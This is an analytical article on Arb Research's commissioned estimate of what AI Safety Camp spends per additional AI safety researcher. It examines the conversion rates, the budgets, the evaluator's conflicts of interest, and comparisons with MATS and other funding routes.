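# Sam Holton and Arb Research's estimate of what AI Safety Camp spends per new AI safety researcher

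## What did Sam Holton and Arb set out to measure, and who paid for it?

Holton and Yagudin (2024) estimate in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* that the camp spends roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each person who becomes an AI safety researcher and would not have done so without it. They estimated that 5 to 10% of participants plausibly fit that description, and divided the camp's proposed yearly budget by that number of people.

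AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and the camp is one of several programmes that train people for it. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin assessed the camp for Arb Research, a research consultancy, and the camp's organisers paid Arb for the work. An "additional researcher" here means someone who works in the field but would not without a programme. The conversion rate is the share of participants who become additional researchers.

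### How the camp works

Anyone with a project idea and some research experience can apply to the camp as a research lead. For camp 9, which ran online from January to April 2024, AI Safety Camp accepted a year of a PhD, an earlier AI safety programme, or a research internship at an AI safety organisation as enough experience. The organisers commented on each draft plan and judged the revised version. They then opened applications for team members, and each research lead chose a team from their project's applicants. Members worked at least five hours a week, including a weekly meeting, usually alongside a degree or a job. The lead steered the project and also did a share of the work.

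The organisers gave research leads the job of selecting applicants partly to save labour. In its December 2023 funding case, AI Safety Camp explained that team applications had been the most time-consuming part of running the programme, and that reviewers often could not tell whether an applicant suited a project that needed particular skills. Research leads usually can tell, and the arrangement also lets the camp grow without competing for the few well-known researchers who have time to mentor. By December 2023, the organisers had run eight editions in five years, with 74 teams and 251 participants.

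People discussing the camp often compare it with MATS, a selective, full-time, in-person programme that pays junior researchers a stipend and pairs them with established AI safety mentors. They also often mention the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which has given grants to the camp in the past and to many individual AI safety researchers.

### The money runs out

The assessment came out while the camp was close to shutting down. Some of its earlier grants had come from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, and the organisers froze $255,000 in case they had to pay it back. In June 2023 they froze a year of salary for three staff. The operations coordinator left, and the two remaining organisers, Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen (who publishes as Remmelt), decided to run camp 9 as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but could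 spend it only on stipends. Participants who opted in could receive $1,000, or $1,500 if they were research leads.

On 24 January 2024, the day after Arb's report appeared, Remmelt and Linsefors (2024), in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, wrote that they had no savings left to do this again and would not run a tenth edition without funding. Camp 9 was under way with 130 participants on 26 projects, which ranged from the theory of agents to copyright litigation. A private donor had given €5,000. Five more donors had offered $7,000 through Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, but that money would go back to them unless the total reached $28,000. Among the reasons to give, the organisers listed Arb's estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, which they called a preliminary result. (The camp did survive: AI Safety Camp later recruited project leads for an edition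 from January to April 2026.)

In the funding case, the organisers gave their reasons for the lack of support from larger funders. They said that there were fewer funders than before, and that the person who had last evaluated them for the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund was too busy to do so again and guessed that most of the new projects would not interest him much. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, had turned down a brief application to replace the FTX money. The organisers had made no other applications there because they thought its grant programmes did not fit the camp. Remmelt added that his public criticism of Open Philanthropy had probably not helped.

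Oliver Habryka, who had assessed the camp for the LTFF, gave a blunter reason in a comment that another reader copied under the appeal. He had looked mainly at the research leads and teams for an upcoming edition, which he thought was the one in 2023. Almost none of them excited him, and he recommended against a grant. He still thought well of the LTFF's earlier grants to the camp, but he considered the newer research leads markedly weaker. He was therefore not comfortable judging the camp by its past record, as he took Arb to be doing. This objection would hold even if every number in Arb's assessment were right.

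### Why count researchers?

Holton and Yagudin base their cost figure only on additional researchers, though they also describe other ways the camp may be useful. Its teams write papers, its participants meet future collaborators, and some find jobs or grants with the help of their project. Holton and Yagudin report that follow-on projects had raised roughly $600,000 in outside grants, and that the median survey respondent had since been in contact with five people from the camp.

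Their justification starts from a formula that they adapt from models of economic growth:

**Field productivity = (number of researchers) × (researcher effort) × (researcher productivity) × (researcher allocation)**

Effort is roughly hours worked. Productivity is the quality of what a researcher produces in a given time. Allocation measures how well the field matches researchers to projects, and usually runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. Holton and Yagudin argue that only the first factor, the number of researchers, can grow without limit. A day has a fixed number of hours, a person's productivity has a maximum, and allocation stops at 1. They cite the growth economist Chad Jones, who argues that rising education and better use of talent must also level off eventually across a whole economy, so its long-run growth depends on population.

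This is fine as an argument about the very long run, but the ceiling of 1 makes no difference until the field gets close to it. For a funder with one grant to make, a factor with a ceiling may still be the cheapest one to raise today. In a field of 400 researchers with an allocation factor of 0.5 (both numbers are invented), adding 40 average researchers raises output by 10%. At $30,000 each, this costs $1.2 million before salaries. Raising allocation from 0.5 to 0.55 also raises output by 10%, so it is the better purchase if somebody can do it for less than $1.2 million by matching people to better projects.

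The word "average" also matters in that example, because the four factors affect one another. If newcomers are less productive than existing researchers, or if nobody has a suitable project for them, adding 10% more researchers lowers the average productivity or the allocation factor, and output rises by less than 10%.

Holton and Yagudin's second argument is better. Three months of part-time work probably cannot permanently change how hard people work or how well they do research, but it might well lead someone to change careers. This is a reason to look at headcount first, whatever one thinks about ceilings. They also say the other three factors are very hard to measure, which is another reason they leave them out.

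Ryan Kidd of MATS objected in a comment on the report that this misses the camp's role in training good research leads, which he believes are what the field mostly lacks. He wrote that several people who went through MATS credit the camp with teaching them to lead research. Holton agreed that this deserved a follow-up analysis. He explained that Arb had generally treated effects it could not model or measure well as negligible, to keep the estimate conservative.

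Only some of the assumptions make the camp look worse than it may be. Holton and Yagudin ignore the benefit to research leads and assume that established researchers gain nothing from attending. But they also make the camp look better by assuming that it does no harm to its participants or to the field, and that more AI safety research is a good thing. They acknowledge that this last assumption could be false if the research is ineffective or adds to the risk from AI.

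They also did not try to judge the quality of anyone's research, and relied on simpler measures such as whether a person had published. They reasoned that AI alignment may have no solution, and that it is often unclear how much a piece of work makes AI safer and how much it just makes AI more capable. Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher who commented under the appeal, thought they should instead have measured the total value of the research that recent alumni went on to produce, because the value of research is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people account for much of the total. Linsefors agreed that the heavy tail matters, but found it harder to know how many of the camp's most successful alumni would have succeeded without it. She had asked Arb to interview those alumni for a second report.

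### The fee and the conflict of interest

The organisers paid Arb $10,000. Remmelt disclosed the sum when a reader asked about the cost, and said it came from separate funding. It is about a sixth of the $58,000 the organisers were seeking to run the cheapest version of the camp. Linsefors said they had been too short of staff to do a proper follow-up study themselves, and that they wanted to test their own belief in the programme. The organisers also wrote in their funding case that whether to bring back in-person camps would depend partly on the evaluation.

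Arb's ties to the camp are probably more awkward than the money. A note added to the report after publication discloses that Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are both alumni of the camp and have friends in its community. The note calls Holton's investigation independent, but adds that Yagudin, Leech and the two organisers were all invited to comment on the text before it came out. Remmelt says that Leech deliberately stood back and appointed Holton, who had no connection with the camp. Yagudin is still a co-author of the report.

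Arb also had a closer tie to the camp than the word "commissioned" conveys, because it is part of the record it was assessing. Holton and Yagudin name Leech as representative of the researchers the camp produced, going by the survey respondents who called it pivotal. They also quote the organisers' list of jobs taken by alumni, which includes two founders of Arb. In a later funding case, AI Safety Camp lists Arb Research first among the organisations that grew out of conversations at the camp. So a consultancy that the camp helped bring about was deciding how much credit the camp should get for outcomes like these. Nothing suggests that anyone hid this, and most of it is in the report itself.

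Kwa commented under Remmelt and Linsefors's appeal that the assessment was not independent because the camp had commissioned it. Remmelt called this a valid concern. He said both organisers had stressed to Arb on a first call that they wanted neutral research, and he advised readers to take the report "with a grain of salt" and to look for unsound premises. Linsefors pointed to two evaluations the camp had not commissioned, a survey about resources for alignment researchers and an essay about the camp, and asked for ideas on how to get more.

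Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, agreed that an independent commission would have been better evidence, but wondered who would have paid for one. He thought the report mostly asked alumni what they made of the camp and what they were doing now, and his own colleagues had told him much the same. He is not neutral either, since he donated the €5,000, and Holton and Yagudin name him as the most impactful of the survey respondents who credited the camp with their move into the field.

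Elsewhere in the discussion, one commenter argued that people are very rarely able to say strongly negative things in public about whoever is paying them, and would make an exception only for an evaluator with a long record of neutral-seeming paid reports. The organisers' side answered that this was a single job and they were unlikely to pay Arb again whatever it found. The commenter thought this helped only a little, because an evaluator feels indebted to a client even when no more money is coming, and future clients are watching. Linsefors replied that she and Remmelt had asked for an honest evaluation and had not tried to influence the result, but conceded that outsiders could not know this.

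The point about future clients is hard to dismiss, because the day after the report appeared, a reader asked in the comments whether Arb would take on similar commissions, and Holton answered that it was definitely interested. An evaluator who wants such work has some reason to avoid a reputation for publishing damaging evaluations of its clients, though a reputation for flattery would presumably hurt its business too.

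Holton, however, had expected virtually all participants to be on their way into AI safety already, and wrote that he was surprised by the number who owed their position to the camp. Readers can recalculate the cost per new researcher from the budgets and percentages in the report, but they have no way to redo the judgement about whose career the camp changed. The conversion rate is based mainly on eight people, two of whom Holton and Yagudin name.

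## How did they arrive at $12,000 to $30,000, and how firm is the figure?

Holton and Yagudin got their conversion rate mainly by tracing the careers of 101 participants in camps 4 to 6, which all ran online and took place long enough ago for later work to have appeared. Of these participants, 67 had written something about AI or AI safety, counting forum posts. Twenty-one (20.8%) had no publication on either subject before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting papers from the camp project itself or its follow-ups.

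Some of those 21 would presumably have published anyway, so Holton and Yagudin treat 20.8% as optimistic. They reviewed each person and excluded anyone who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 7.9%, whose careers had plausibly shifted towards AI safety after the camp.

They also surveyed participants from every edition and got 24 replies, about a tenth of all participants. Four respondents (16.7%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, though the report gives the number as five elsewhere. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already heading. People with strong feelings about a programme are more likely to answer a survey about it, so Holton thought 16.7% was probably too high. If none of the other 225 participants converted, the rate would be 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. That is too low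 to fit the tracking data, because eight real converts from camps 4 to 6 alone would be 3.2% of all participants.

Holton thought 7.9% was the most reasonable of these figures. He widened it to a range of 5 to 10%, and gave a 70% probability that the true rate would fall within it if the camp continued as it was.

### From a rate to a cost

The rest is one division:

**Cost per additional researcher = annual budget / (participants × conversion rate)**

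Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants a year, not counting research leads. Camp 4 had 32 and camp 9 had 130. For the budget they used both ends of what the organisers had proposed, $60,000 and $300,000. Two budgets and two rates give four results:

- $60,000 at 10%: $6,000
- $60,000 at 5%: $12,000
- $300,000 at 10%: $30,000
- $300,000 at 5%: $60,000

At a conversion rate of 5 to 10%, the cheap version of the camp costs $6,000 to $12,000 per additional researcher, and the expensive version costs $30,000 to $60,000. The headline range runs from the top of the first range to the bottom of the second. Each end therefore combines a favourable input with an unfavourable one, since $12,000 assumes the small budget and the low rate, while $30,000 assumes the large budget and the high rate. The headline range is not a confidence interval, and Holton's 70% applies only to the conversion rate.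 The budget is not uncertain in the same way, because a donor knows roughly which version of the camp the money is for. Later in the report, when Holton and Yagudin compare the camp with paying an existing researcher, they use about $40,000, which is outside the headline range.

The table below reruns the formula with the rates they measured, again for 100 participants.

| Conversion rate | Where it comes from | $60,000 budget | $300,000 budget |
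|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | Survey, if no non-respondent converted | $37,500 | $187,500 |
| 7.9% | Tracking, without people who had research experience | $7,600 | $38,000 |
| 20.8% | Tracking, everyone who first published after the camp | $2,900 | $14,400 |

Even if Holton and Yagudin classified all eight people correctly, sampling error alone makes the middle row imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for 8 out of 101 runs from about 4% to 15%, which implies $4,000 to $15,000 per additional researcher with the small budget and $20,000 to $75,000 with the large one.

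The camp's actual fundraising has been closer to the small budget. Remmelt, Linsefors and Kralisch (2024), in *Funding Case*, report that it raised $103,000 from all sources over the previous twelve months, including $65,500 through Manifund for camp 10. If the 7.9% rate is right, $103,000 for 100 participants works out at about $13,000 per additional researcher, close to the bottom of the headline range.

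### Would they have become researchers anyway?

Holton and Yagudin had no comparison group, so they could not observe what similar people did without the camp. They acknowledge that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, and that someone who becomes much more involved afterwards may not have needed the camp to do so.

Excluding people with research experience only partly deals with this. It leaves out a machine-learning researcher who had never considered safety work before the camp, even though the camp may well have changed that person's career. It still counts someone who has never done research but has been reading about alignment for two years and is applying to every available programme.

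Some evidence suggests that the camp attracted many people of the second kind. Before Arb's assessment, Charlie Steiner, an independent alignment researcher, interviewed a sample of participants and mentors without being commissioned by the camp. His *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* describes the participants as skilled people who already accepted the arguments for alignment research but had little research experience. Many had spent one to three years thinking about the subject. They would easily pass Arb's filter.

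Before the interviews, Steiner attributed about 35% of the camp's value to signalling (a finished project shows others what a newcomer can do) and 25% to the research itself. Afterwards, he attributed about 35% to letting people test whether the work suited them, 30% to signalling and 15% to the research. These percentages are impressions, and he did not count converts. His interviewees tended to leave more confident that they could contribute, but they were already getting more involved, and he found it hard to separate the two. Arb's survey fits his account fairly well, since twice as many respondents reported a nudge as reported a turning point. All this is a reason to lean towards the lower half of the 5 to 10% range.

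Arb could have looked up rejected applicants the same way it looked up participants. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison of participants with rejected applicants. She credits AI Safety Camp as the only one to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. A commenter from MATS replied that the camp probably did so because its fundraising was going badly. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed out, and checking who is working full-time on AI safety eighteen months later. Most of this information is already public, so nobody would need to fill in a survey.

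The camp is probably too small to do this alone. If 21% of participants first published after the camp, and 13% of similar rejected applicants did so over the same period, a study would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The first eight editions had 251 participants in total. An alumnus who commented on Arb's report recalled that the 2018 camp admitted about 80% of applicants, so early editions may not have had many rejected applicants either. Thomas-Walters expects most programmes to face the same difficulty and suggests pooling their data.

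Publication is also a crude test of whether someone has become a researcher. A person counts among the 21 after a single AI paper, even if it has no bearing on safety. The test misses people who went into policy or engineering and never published. It also misses people who were slow to publish, since those from camp 6, in spring 2022, had less than two years to produce a first paper before the report came out.

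### Applying an old rate to a new camp

Camps 4 to 6 had about 34 tracked participants each, and the formula applies their conversion rate to a camp of 100. Camp 9 finished with 159 participants and only two staff, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. Teams also grew, from an average of between three and four people over the first eight editions to about six in camp 9. AI Safety Camp lists 23 members for one camp 10 project on how AI models process numerical data over time. Members of a team that large probably get less from the research lead than members of a team of three.

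The camp also became less selective. It received about 220 team applications a year from 2022 to 2024, but admitted far more people in 2024 than in 2023. The effect on the conversion rate is unclear, because weaker applicants are less likely to become researchers, but strong ones are more likely to have entered the field without the camp. In the comments under Remmelt and Linsefors's appeal, Linsefors argued that being less selective lets the camp find talented people whom selective programmes overlook.

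In a pessimistic case, a camp of 100 would produce the same two or three additional researchers as a camp of 34. The cost per additional researcher would then be about $22,500 on the small budget and $112,500 on the large one. However, the organisers planned to take 120 team members on the large budget, and using that number instead of 100 lowers the $30,000 figure to $25,000.

Habryka thought the research leads had become markedly weaker, which is another reason to doubt that the old rate still holds. He had considered funding only the teams he was excited about, but there were too few. Linsefors and Bushnaq disagreed with this sort of pessimism about the newer format. Linsefors said the project plans and the leads' own share of the work largely made up for their inexperience. Bushnaq, who had looked only briefly at the camp 9 projects, thought they were no worse on average than those in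 his own edition, which surprised him because established mentors had proposed the earlier ones. Both wanted the camp to continue, and neither offered data to support their views.

Grants to follow-on projects provide some outside evidence. Remmelt and colleagues list about $1.4 million in total. The largest share, $594,000, went to a camp 8 project on policy proposals for high-risk AI, with Open Philanthropy among its four funders. Camp 8 ran in 2023 and is probably the edition Habryka recommended against funding. So at least one team from the newer camps impressed several funders, though this does not refute a claim about the average research lead. Another $305,000 went to a camp 7 project. Remmelt reports the same sum for a project he leads, so this money probably shows little about how well the camp develops newcomers.

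The result may not carry over to in-person camps either. The alumnus who recalled the 2018 admission rate thought the camp had mainly encouraged him to see himself as someone who could do this work, and he guessed that this effect was twenty times stronger in person. Steiner's interviewees tended to think they would prefer working remotely, but they had not tried both. Holton said he trusted the data from camps 4 to 6 more because the earlier in-person camps probably attracted people who were already unusually committed.

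### Unpaid time and uncounted benefits

The formula leaves out the hours that participants give for free. If 100 people each worked 10 hours a week (twice the minimum for camp 9) for 12 weeks, they would put in 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. At a conversion rate of 7.9%, that is roughly 1,500 hours per additional researcher. If an hour is worth $20 (an invented figure), that time is worth $30,000, about four times the cash cost per additional researcher on the small budget.

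A donor who only wants to know what their money achieves can reasonably ignore the participants' time. Participants choose to take part, most seem to enjoy it, and some of the hours produce useful research. For the field, the time is a loss to the extent that people would otherwise have spent it on something better. Linsefors mentioned one participant who regretted joining because they concluded they would have learned more by spending the time elsewhere. She also said she regularly met alumni who told her how useful the camp had been.

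Other omissions make the camp look worse than it is. Holton and Yagudin leave out the benefits to research leads and established researchers, and Arb's conversion rate excludes people who would have entered the field anyway but did so sooner because of the camp. Remmelt and colleagues quote one such person, Ariel Gil, whose organisation AI Standards Lab began as a camp project. He guessed that without the camp he would have started full-time work in the field at least a year later.

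If a research career lasts ten years and a nudge from the camp brings its start forward by one, each nudge is worth a tenth of an additional researcher. Counting the eight nudged survey respondents would then add 0.8 to the four who called the camp pivotal, and lower the cost per researcher by about a sixth. That change is small compared with the uncertainty about the rate itself. Benefits to research leads could matter more, because a good research lead makes several other people productive, but nobody has measured those benefits.

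### A few people may matter most

Holton and Yagudin thought Fabien Roger of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, seemed representative of the eight people from the tracking data, and Alex Mallen of the research group EleutherAI seemed the most impactful. They also mention another alumnus, Rai (Michael) Pokorny, who went from software engineering at Google to OpenAI's Superalignment team, but they think the camp played a smaller part in his career.

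These names help show why Kwa objects to simply counting researchers. Suppose one of the eight produces half of the group's total value but would have entered the field anyway. Excluding that person lowers the conversion rate only from 7.9% to 6.9%, but it halves the value the camp can claim. It is therefore far more important for an evaluator to be right about the one or two strongest alumni than about the rest.

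Linsefors replied that the camp has some very successful alumni, but her own example shows how hard it is to tell how much the camp contributed to their success. She cited the publication record of Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research to show that alumni publish a great deal after the camp. Hobbhahn wrote in the same discussion that the camp had influenced his decision to go deeper into AI safety, but that MATS had done more for him. Elsewhere he has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. Bushnaq, who also works at Apollo, wrote that MATS could not have replaced the camp for him, and that without the camp there was a good chance he would never have entered the field.

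Arb seems never to have published the second report, which was to include interviews with such alumni. Neither Remmelt and colleagues' December 2024 account of the camp's track record nor AI Safety Camp's early 2026 fundraiser for camp 12 cites one. By May 2026, Holton's author page on the forum LessWrong showed only his and Yagudin's original assessment. The interviews may still exist in private, since Arb describes most of its 2025 work as private in a review reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research Work Portfolio*. Without them, readers have to rely on remarks like Hobbhahn's and Bushnaq's, which both men wrote under an appeal for money to keep the camp running.

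## Is the camp cheaper than MATS and other ways of gaining researchers?

Holton and Yagudin compared their estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher with the other ways in which funders gain researchers, which they divided into push and pull mechanisms. A push mechanism, such as the camp or MATS, helps someone through a stage of training, for example with teaching or with money to live on while they study. A pull mechanism, such as a well-paid research post, pays people who have already completed the stage, which gives others a reason to complete it.

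Their benchmark for push was the LTFF's "upskilling" grants, which pay for time to learn research skills and averaged $53,000 a year. For pull, they estimated from the same grants database that funding an AI safety researcher costs about $80,000 a year. Salaries ranged from $60,000 for a junior independent researcher to a base of $200,000 to $300,000 at private organisations, and to about $1 million at OpenAI or Anthropic, including equity.

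They concluded that the camp compares favourably with the training grants, even on the generous assumption that every grant produces an additional researcher. That is true of their headline range but not of their pessimistic case of $60,000, which is above the $53,000 benchmark for grants. The benchmark is also a yearly rate, so a six-month grant would cost $26,500. If every recipient became an additional researcher, such grants would be cheaper than the top of the camp's headline range. Nobody has measured what share of recipients do, but if half did, the grants would cost $53,000 per additional researcher.

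The camp is cheap partly because most participants work unpaid, while a grant also pays the recipient's living costs. Valuing participants' time as before, at 120 hours each and the same invented $20 an hour, raises the two ends of the headline range to $60,000 and $54,000, both slightly above the grant benchmark.

Salaries are a worse benchmark because the $80,000 pays for a year of research, whereas the camp's money produces a researcher who still needs a salary. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected to comparing the two because a funder cannot have one without the other. He also doubted that pay draws people into the field. Many MATS scholars had highly paid industry jobs, or could have had them, and accepted stipends of $30 to $50 an hour because they wanted to work on AI safety and had no better way to start.

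### What MATS costs

Holton and Yagudin wrote that they had no comparable data for MATS, but MATS has published what it spends per person. In 2023, it estimated that putting one scholar through the programme cost about $35,000, excluding staff time. Donations paid for 8.5 extra scholars in the winter of 2023–24 at $22,400 each, and MATS expected each extra scholar in summer 2024 to cost $24,400. Adding one person to an existing cohort is presumably cheaper because much of the office and event spending stays the same.

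The price has since gone up. In Howard and Tremlett (2025), *What would your organisation do with extra funding?*, Kidd said that each additional MATS fellow (the newer word for scholar) would cost $40,800. That figure is probably out of date too. For summer 2026, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget. For the twelve-week programme that starts in January 2027, it advertises $6,400 a month, plus up to $16,000 a month for computing on the technical tracks. A fellow who used the full computing allowance would cost about $60,000 before housing, meals and travel, although many may use much less.

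Marius Hobbhahn, who has been through both programmes, commented under Remmelt and Linsefors's appeal that the camp was probably about 50 times cheaper than MATS, though he said he had not researched this. One reader multiplied Arb's estimate by 50 and asked whether a new researcher from MATS could really cost $600,000 to $1.5 million. The organisers' side replied that Hobbhahn presumably meant the cost per participant, which is $600 to $3,000 at the camp, and guessed that MATS spends around $50,000 per person.

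By MATS's own figure of $35,000 per participant, the camp is 12 to 58 times cheaper. At $40,800, it is 14 to 68 times cheaper. If the camp takes 100 people on the $103,000 it actually raised in one year, it is roughly 34 to 40 times cheaper. So "50x" is about right for the cheap version of the camp but far too high for the expensive one.

The cost per additional researcher also depends on the conversion rate, so none of this settles it. A programme that costs 40 times as much per participant as the camp matches it if its participants are 40 times as likely to become additional researchers. No programme could do that if the camp's rate is 5 to 10%, because its own rate would have to exceed 100%. But the camp's budget is uncertain enough that the difference in cost per participant may be much smaller. The table below shows the conversion rates MATS would need to match the camp's $30,000 and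 $60,000 per additional researcher. It is only an illustration, since nobody has published MATS's actual rate.

| MATS's cost per person | Rate needed to match $30,000 | Rate needed to match $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $24,400 (each extra scholar, summer 2024) | 81% | 41% |
| $35,000 (average without staff time, 2023) | 117% | 58% |
| $40,800 (each extra fellow, late 2025) | 136% | 68% |

A rate above 100% is conceivable, because a fellow who founds an organisation may bring others into the field. Kidd reports that 10% of alumni from before 2025 have founded AI safety organisations or teams.

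He also reports that 80% of those alumni work on AI safety, but this overstates the conversion rate because it includes people who would have entered the field anyway. Arb's survey of the camp shows how much difference that can make. Of the 24 people who replied, 17 (71%) worked on AI safety or had a side project in it, but only four called the camp pivotal.

In the winter of 2023–24, MATS asked its scholars what they expected they would otherwise be doing. Independent alignment research without a mentor was the answer for 24%, the same with a mentor for 13%, working at a technology company outside alignment for 21%, and taking classes for 13%. The question covered only that winter, so the answers don't give a conversion rate either. Someone at a technology company might have moved into safety a year later, and an independent researcher might have run out of money and left the field.

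### Conversion or acceleration

Kidd's main reply to Arb was that additional researchers are the wrong thing to count for MATS. He believes that a large part of its impact comes from helping people who might have entered the field anyway become competent much sooner. In his account, researchers take a long time to develop, and many drop out along the way. Newcomers often need something like an apprenticeship, because experienced researchers know a good deal that nobody has written down. Without MATS, he thinks, junior researchers would get a grant, move to a city with a research community and hope that a mentor answered their emails.

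If he is right, MATS could be worth its price even with a low conversion rate, and the percentages in the table would not measure most of what it does.

The evidence for acceleration comes from a survey that MATS ran in 2024 of people from its first four programmes. It got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Ten per cent said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Far more, 78%, said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. These answers are about papers and forum posts, not careers, but they fit Kidd's emphasis on acceleration rather poorly, because more respondents thought that MATS had made a piece of work possible than thought it had sped one up.

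Some individual replies are closer to his account. The founder of Timaeus, a research organisation, thought its research agenda would probably have existed anyway, but that MATS had sped it up by more than a year. Another alumnus wrote that they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, which is a case of conversion, but they were unsure whether this was a good thing.

A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, received 123 replies. MATS reports nothing from it about acceleration, but does report how alumni thought the programme had helped them. Thirty-two mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A better CV or reference may get someone a job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have taken, which helps the alumnus a great deal but adds less to the field. MATS warns that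 the people who replied were disproportionately engaged and successful, and treats the results as an upper bound.

Holton accepted most of Kidd's argument. He saw MATS as a next step for many camp participants. He also agreed that cost per researcher cannot be cleanly compared between programmes at different stages, because such programmes are complements, not substitutes. He hoped to model how a funder should divide money between conversion and acceleration.

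Linsefors also thought the programmes were complementary, but she rejected the idea that they were successive stages. Kidd had drawn a pipeline that takes people from learning about the problem to being able to work on it, and suggested judging each programme by how well it moves people through its own section. Linsefors replied that people's careers are not that linear, and that such diagrams make the camp and MATS look like better and worse versions of the same thing. One person who had led a project at one camp was an ordinary team member at the next, and Linsefors saw this as lending expertise, not as a step backwards. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey had gone from MATS to a project at the camp. These anecdotes do not show that the usual order is wrong, but they do show that a funder cannot treat the camp simply as the cheap first half of MATS.

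### Who gets in

The two programmes also start with different people. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants for its main research phase, and individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. For the following summer, it had 1,220 applicants and expected to take 3 to 5%. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied and MATS made around 120 offers, or 5 to 6%.

In the comments on AI Safety Camp's appeal, Thomas Kwa argued that the camp should no longer expect to attract the best people, because MATS had become more prestigious and others went straight to residencies at AI companies. Like Kwa, MATS thinks value is heavy-tailed. It expects most of its impact to come from its most promising applicants, and would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one.

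If this is right, one additional researcher from MATS may be worth several from the camp. If one were worth three, MATS would need only a third of the conversion rates in the table. At $40,800 per fellow, it would match the camp's figure of $30,000 per new researcher with a conversion rate of 45%, and the figure of $60,000 with a rate of 23%. But a strong applicant may also be more likely to find another way into the field, which would lower the conversion rate. Kidd's evidence against this is that many of the people MATS rejects are very capable, some with AI safety experience, and still cannot find anything better to do.

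Linsefors agreed that the camp's participants are weaker on average. She replied to Kwa that for MATS to be the only kind of programme worth running, the top talent would have to be all that mattered and MATS would have to never reject anyone worth accepting. She was unsure about the first condition and thought the second was plainly false, since some people attend the camp and get into MATS later.

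Gavin Leech of Arb would not compare the two programmes directly either. He thought somebody should offer a place to roughly 80% of seriously interested people, which MATS is too selective to do. He also thought rejection does some harm to people who are unsure of themselves. He considered AI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, a better comparison than MATS for the camp's admissions.

### Dividing the credit

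People who attend both programmes also make the costs harder to compare. One commenter on Arb's report had left a job and spent four months learning and working on a camp project, while also taking AI Safety Fundamentals. The commenter then did two rounds of MATS and received grants for independent research, of which about a year had been used and eight and a half months remained. At Arb's $80,000 a year, the grants alone would total about $137,000. The camp may well have started this career, but it accounted for a tiny share of the cost.

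If the camp and MATS each count this person as one additional researcher, they report two researchers between them when the field has gained only one. Kidd mentioned the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that avoids this double counting. Each programme is credited with the amount it contributes when it is added, averaged over every order in which the programmes could have been added.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone has a 20% chance of becoming a researcher with only the camp, 40% with only MATS, 80% with both and none with neither. If we credit each programme with how much the chance falls without it, the camp gets 40 percentage points and MATS gets 60, which add up to more than the total of 80. The Shapley value instead averages what a programme adds on its own and what it adds to the other. The camp gets 30 points (the average of 20 and 40) and MATS gets 50 (the average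 of 40 and 60), which add up to 80.

To use the rule, an evaluator would need to know each person's chances under all four conditions, which nobody knows. Holton and Yagudin made no deduction for other programmes when they counted the eight people whose careers had plausibly shifted. Linsefors said the plan was simply to ask alumni who had done more than one programme, and that the answers would be in Arb's second report, which seems never to have appeared.

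### Quality-adjusted research years

A measure that counted conversion, acceleration and quality together would avoid some of these problems. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had commissioned models that use such a measure, the quality-adjusted research year, before Arb's assessment came out. One unit is a year of full-time work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability who is at their most productive. The work has to be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

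The value of a participant's career is the sum, over all its years, of this product:

**Research time × role × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI**

A programme's benefit is this total with the programme minus the total without it. A scientist's work has a role weight of 1, a professor's 10, and an engineer's or PhD student's 0.1.

After a reader pointed him to these models, Holton tried a quick version for the camp. He assumed that each additional researcher does ten quality-adjusted years of work and costs $30,000, which gives 333 years per $1 million. He thought this was similar to the Center's result for MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates. But the Center's final figure for MLSS is 19, and its closest figure to 333 is 340, for undergraduate research stipends.

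Another commenter, Joel Becker, thought 333 was much too high. The Center counts each year of research as worth 20% less than the year before, so ten years of work starting today are worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ..., or about 4.5 years. An endless career would be worth 5. Becker also pointed to the low weight for engineers. Holton then assumed that half of the new researchers become scientists, ignored the other half, and got 333 × 0.45 / 2, or about 75 years per $1 million. He added that newcomers take time to enter the field, and that a three-year delay would halve the result to about 38.

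All these figures assume $30,000 per researcher. Without the delay, the same assumptions give about 186 years per $1 million if the figure is $12,000 per researcher, and about 37 if it is $60,000.

The Center for AI Safety calculated benchmarks for paying people directly of 170 for a research scientist funded for one year and 35 for a PhD student funded for five. These rest on very different weights from the camp's 75. The Center assumed that the scientist has ten times the average ability and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, while Holton applied neither multiplier to the camp's alumni. Without the two multipliers, the scientist's 170 falls to 1.7, and the camp goes from less than half as cost-effective as paying a scientist to more than 40 times as cost-effective.

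Holton's version also leaves out ten years of salary, while the cost given for the scientist is the cost of employing one. If one funder paid for the training and then $80,000 a year for ten years, the camp's figure would fall from 75 to about 2.7. The result therefore depends much more on relevance, ability and who pays the salary than on anything Arb measured at the camp. The Center modelled neither the camp nor MATS, and calls its own results a starting point for discussion.

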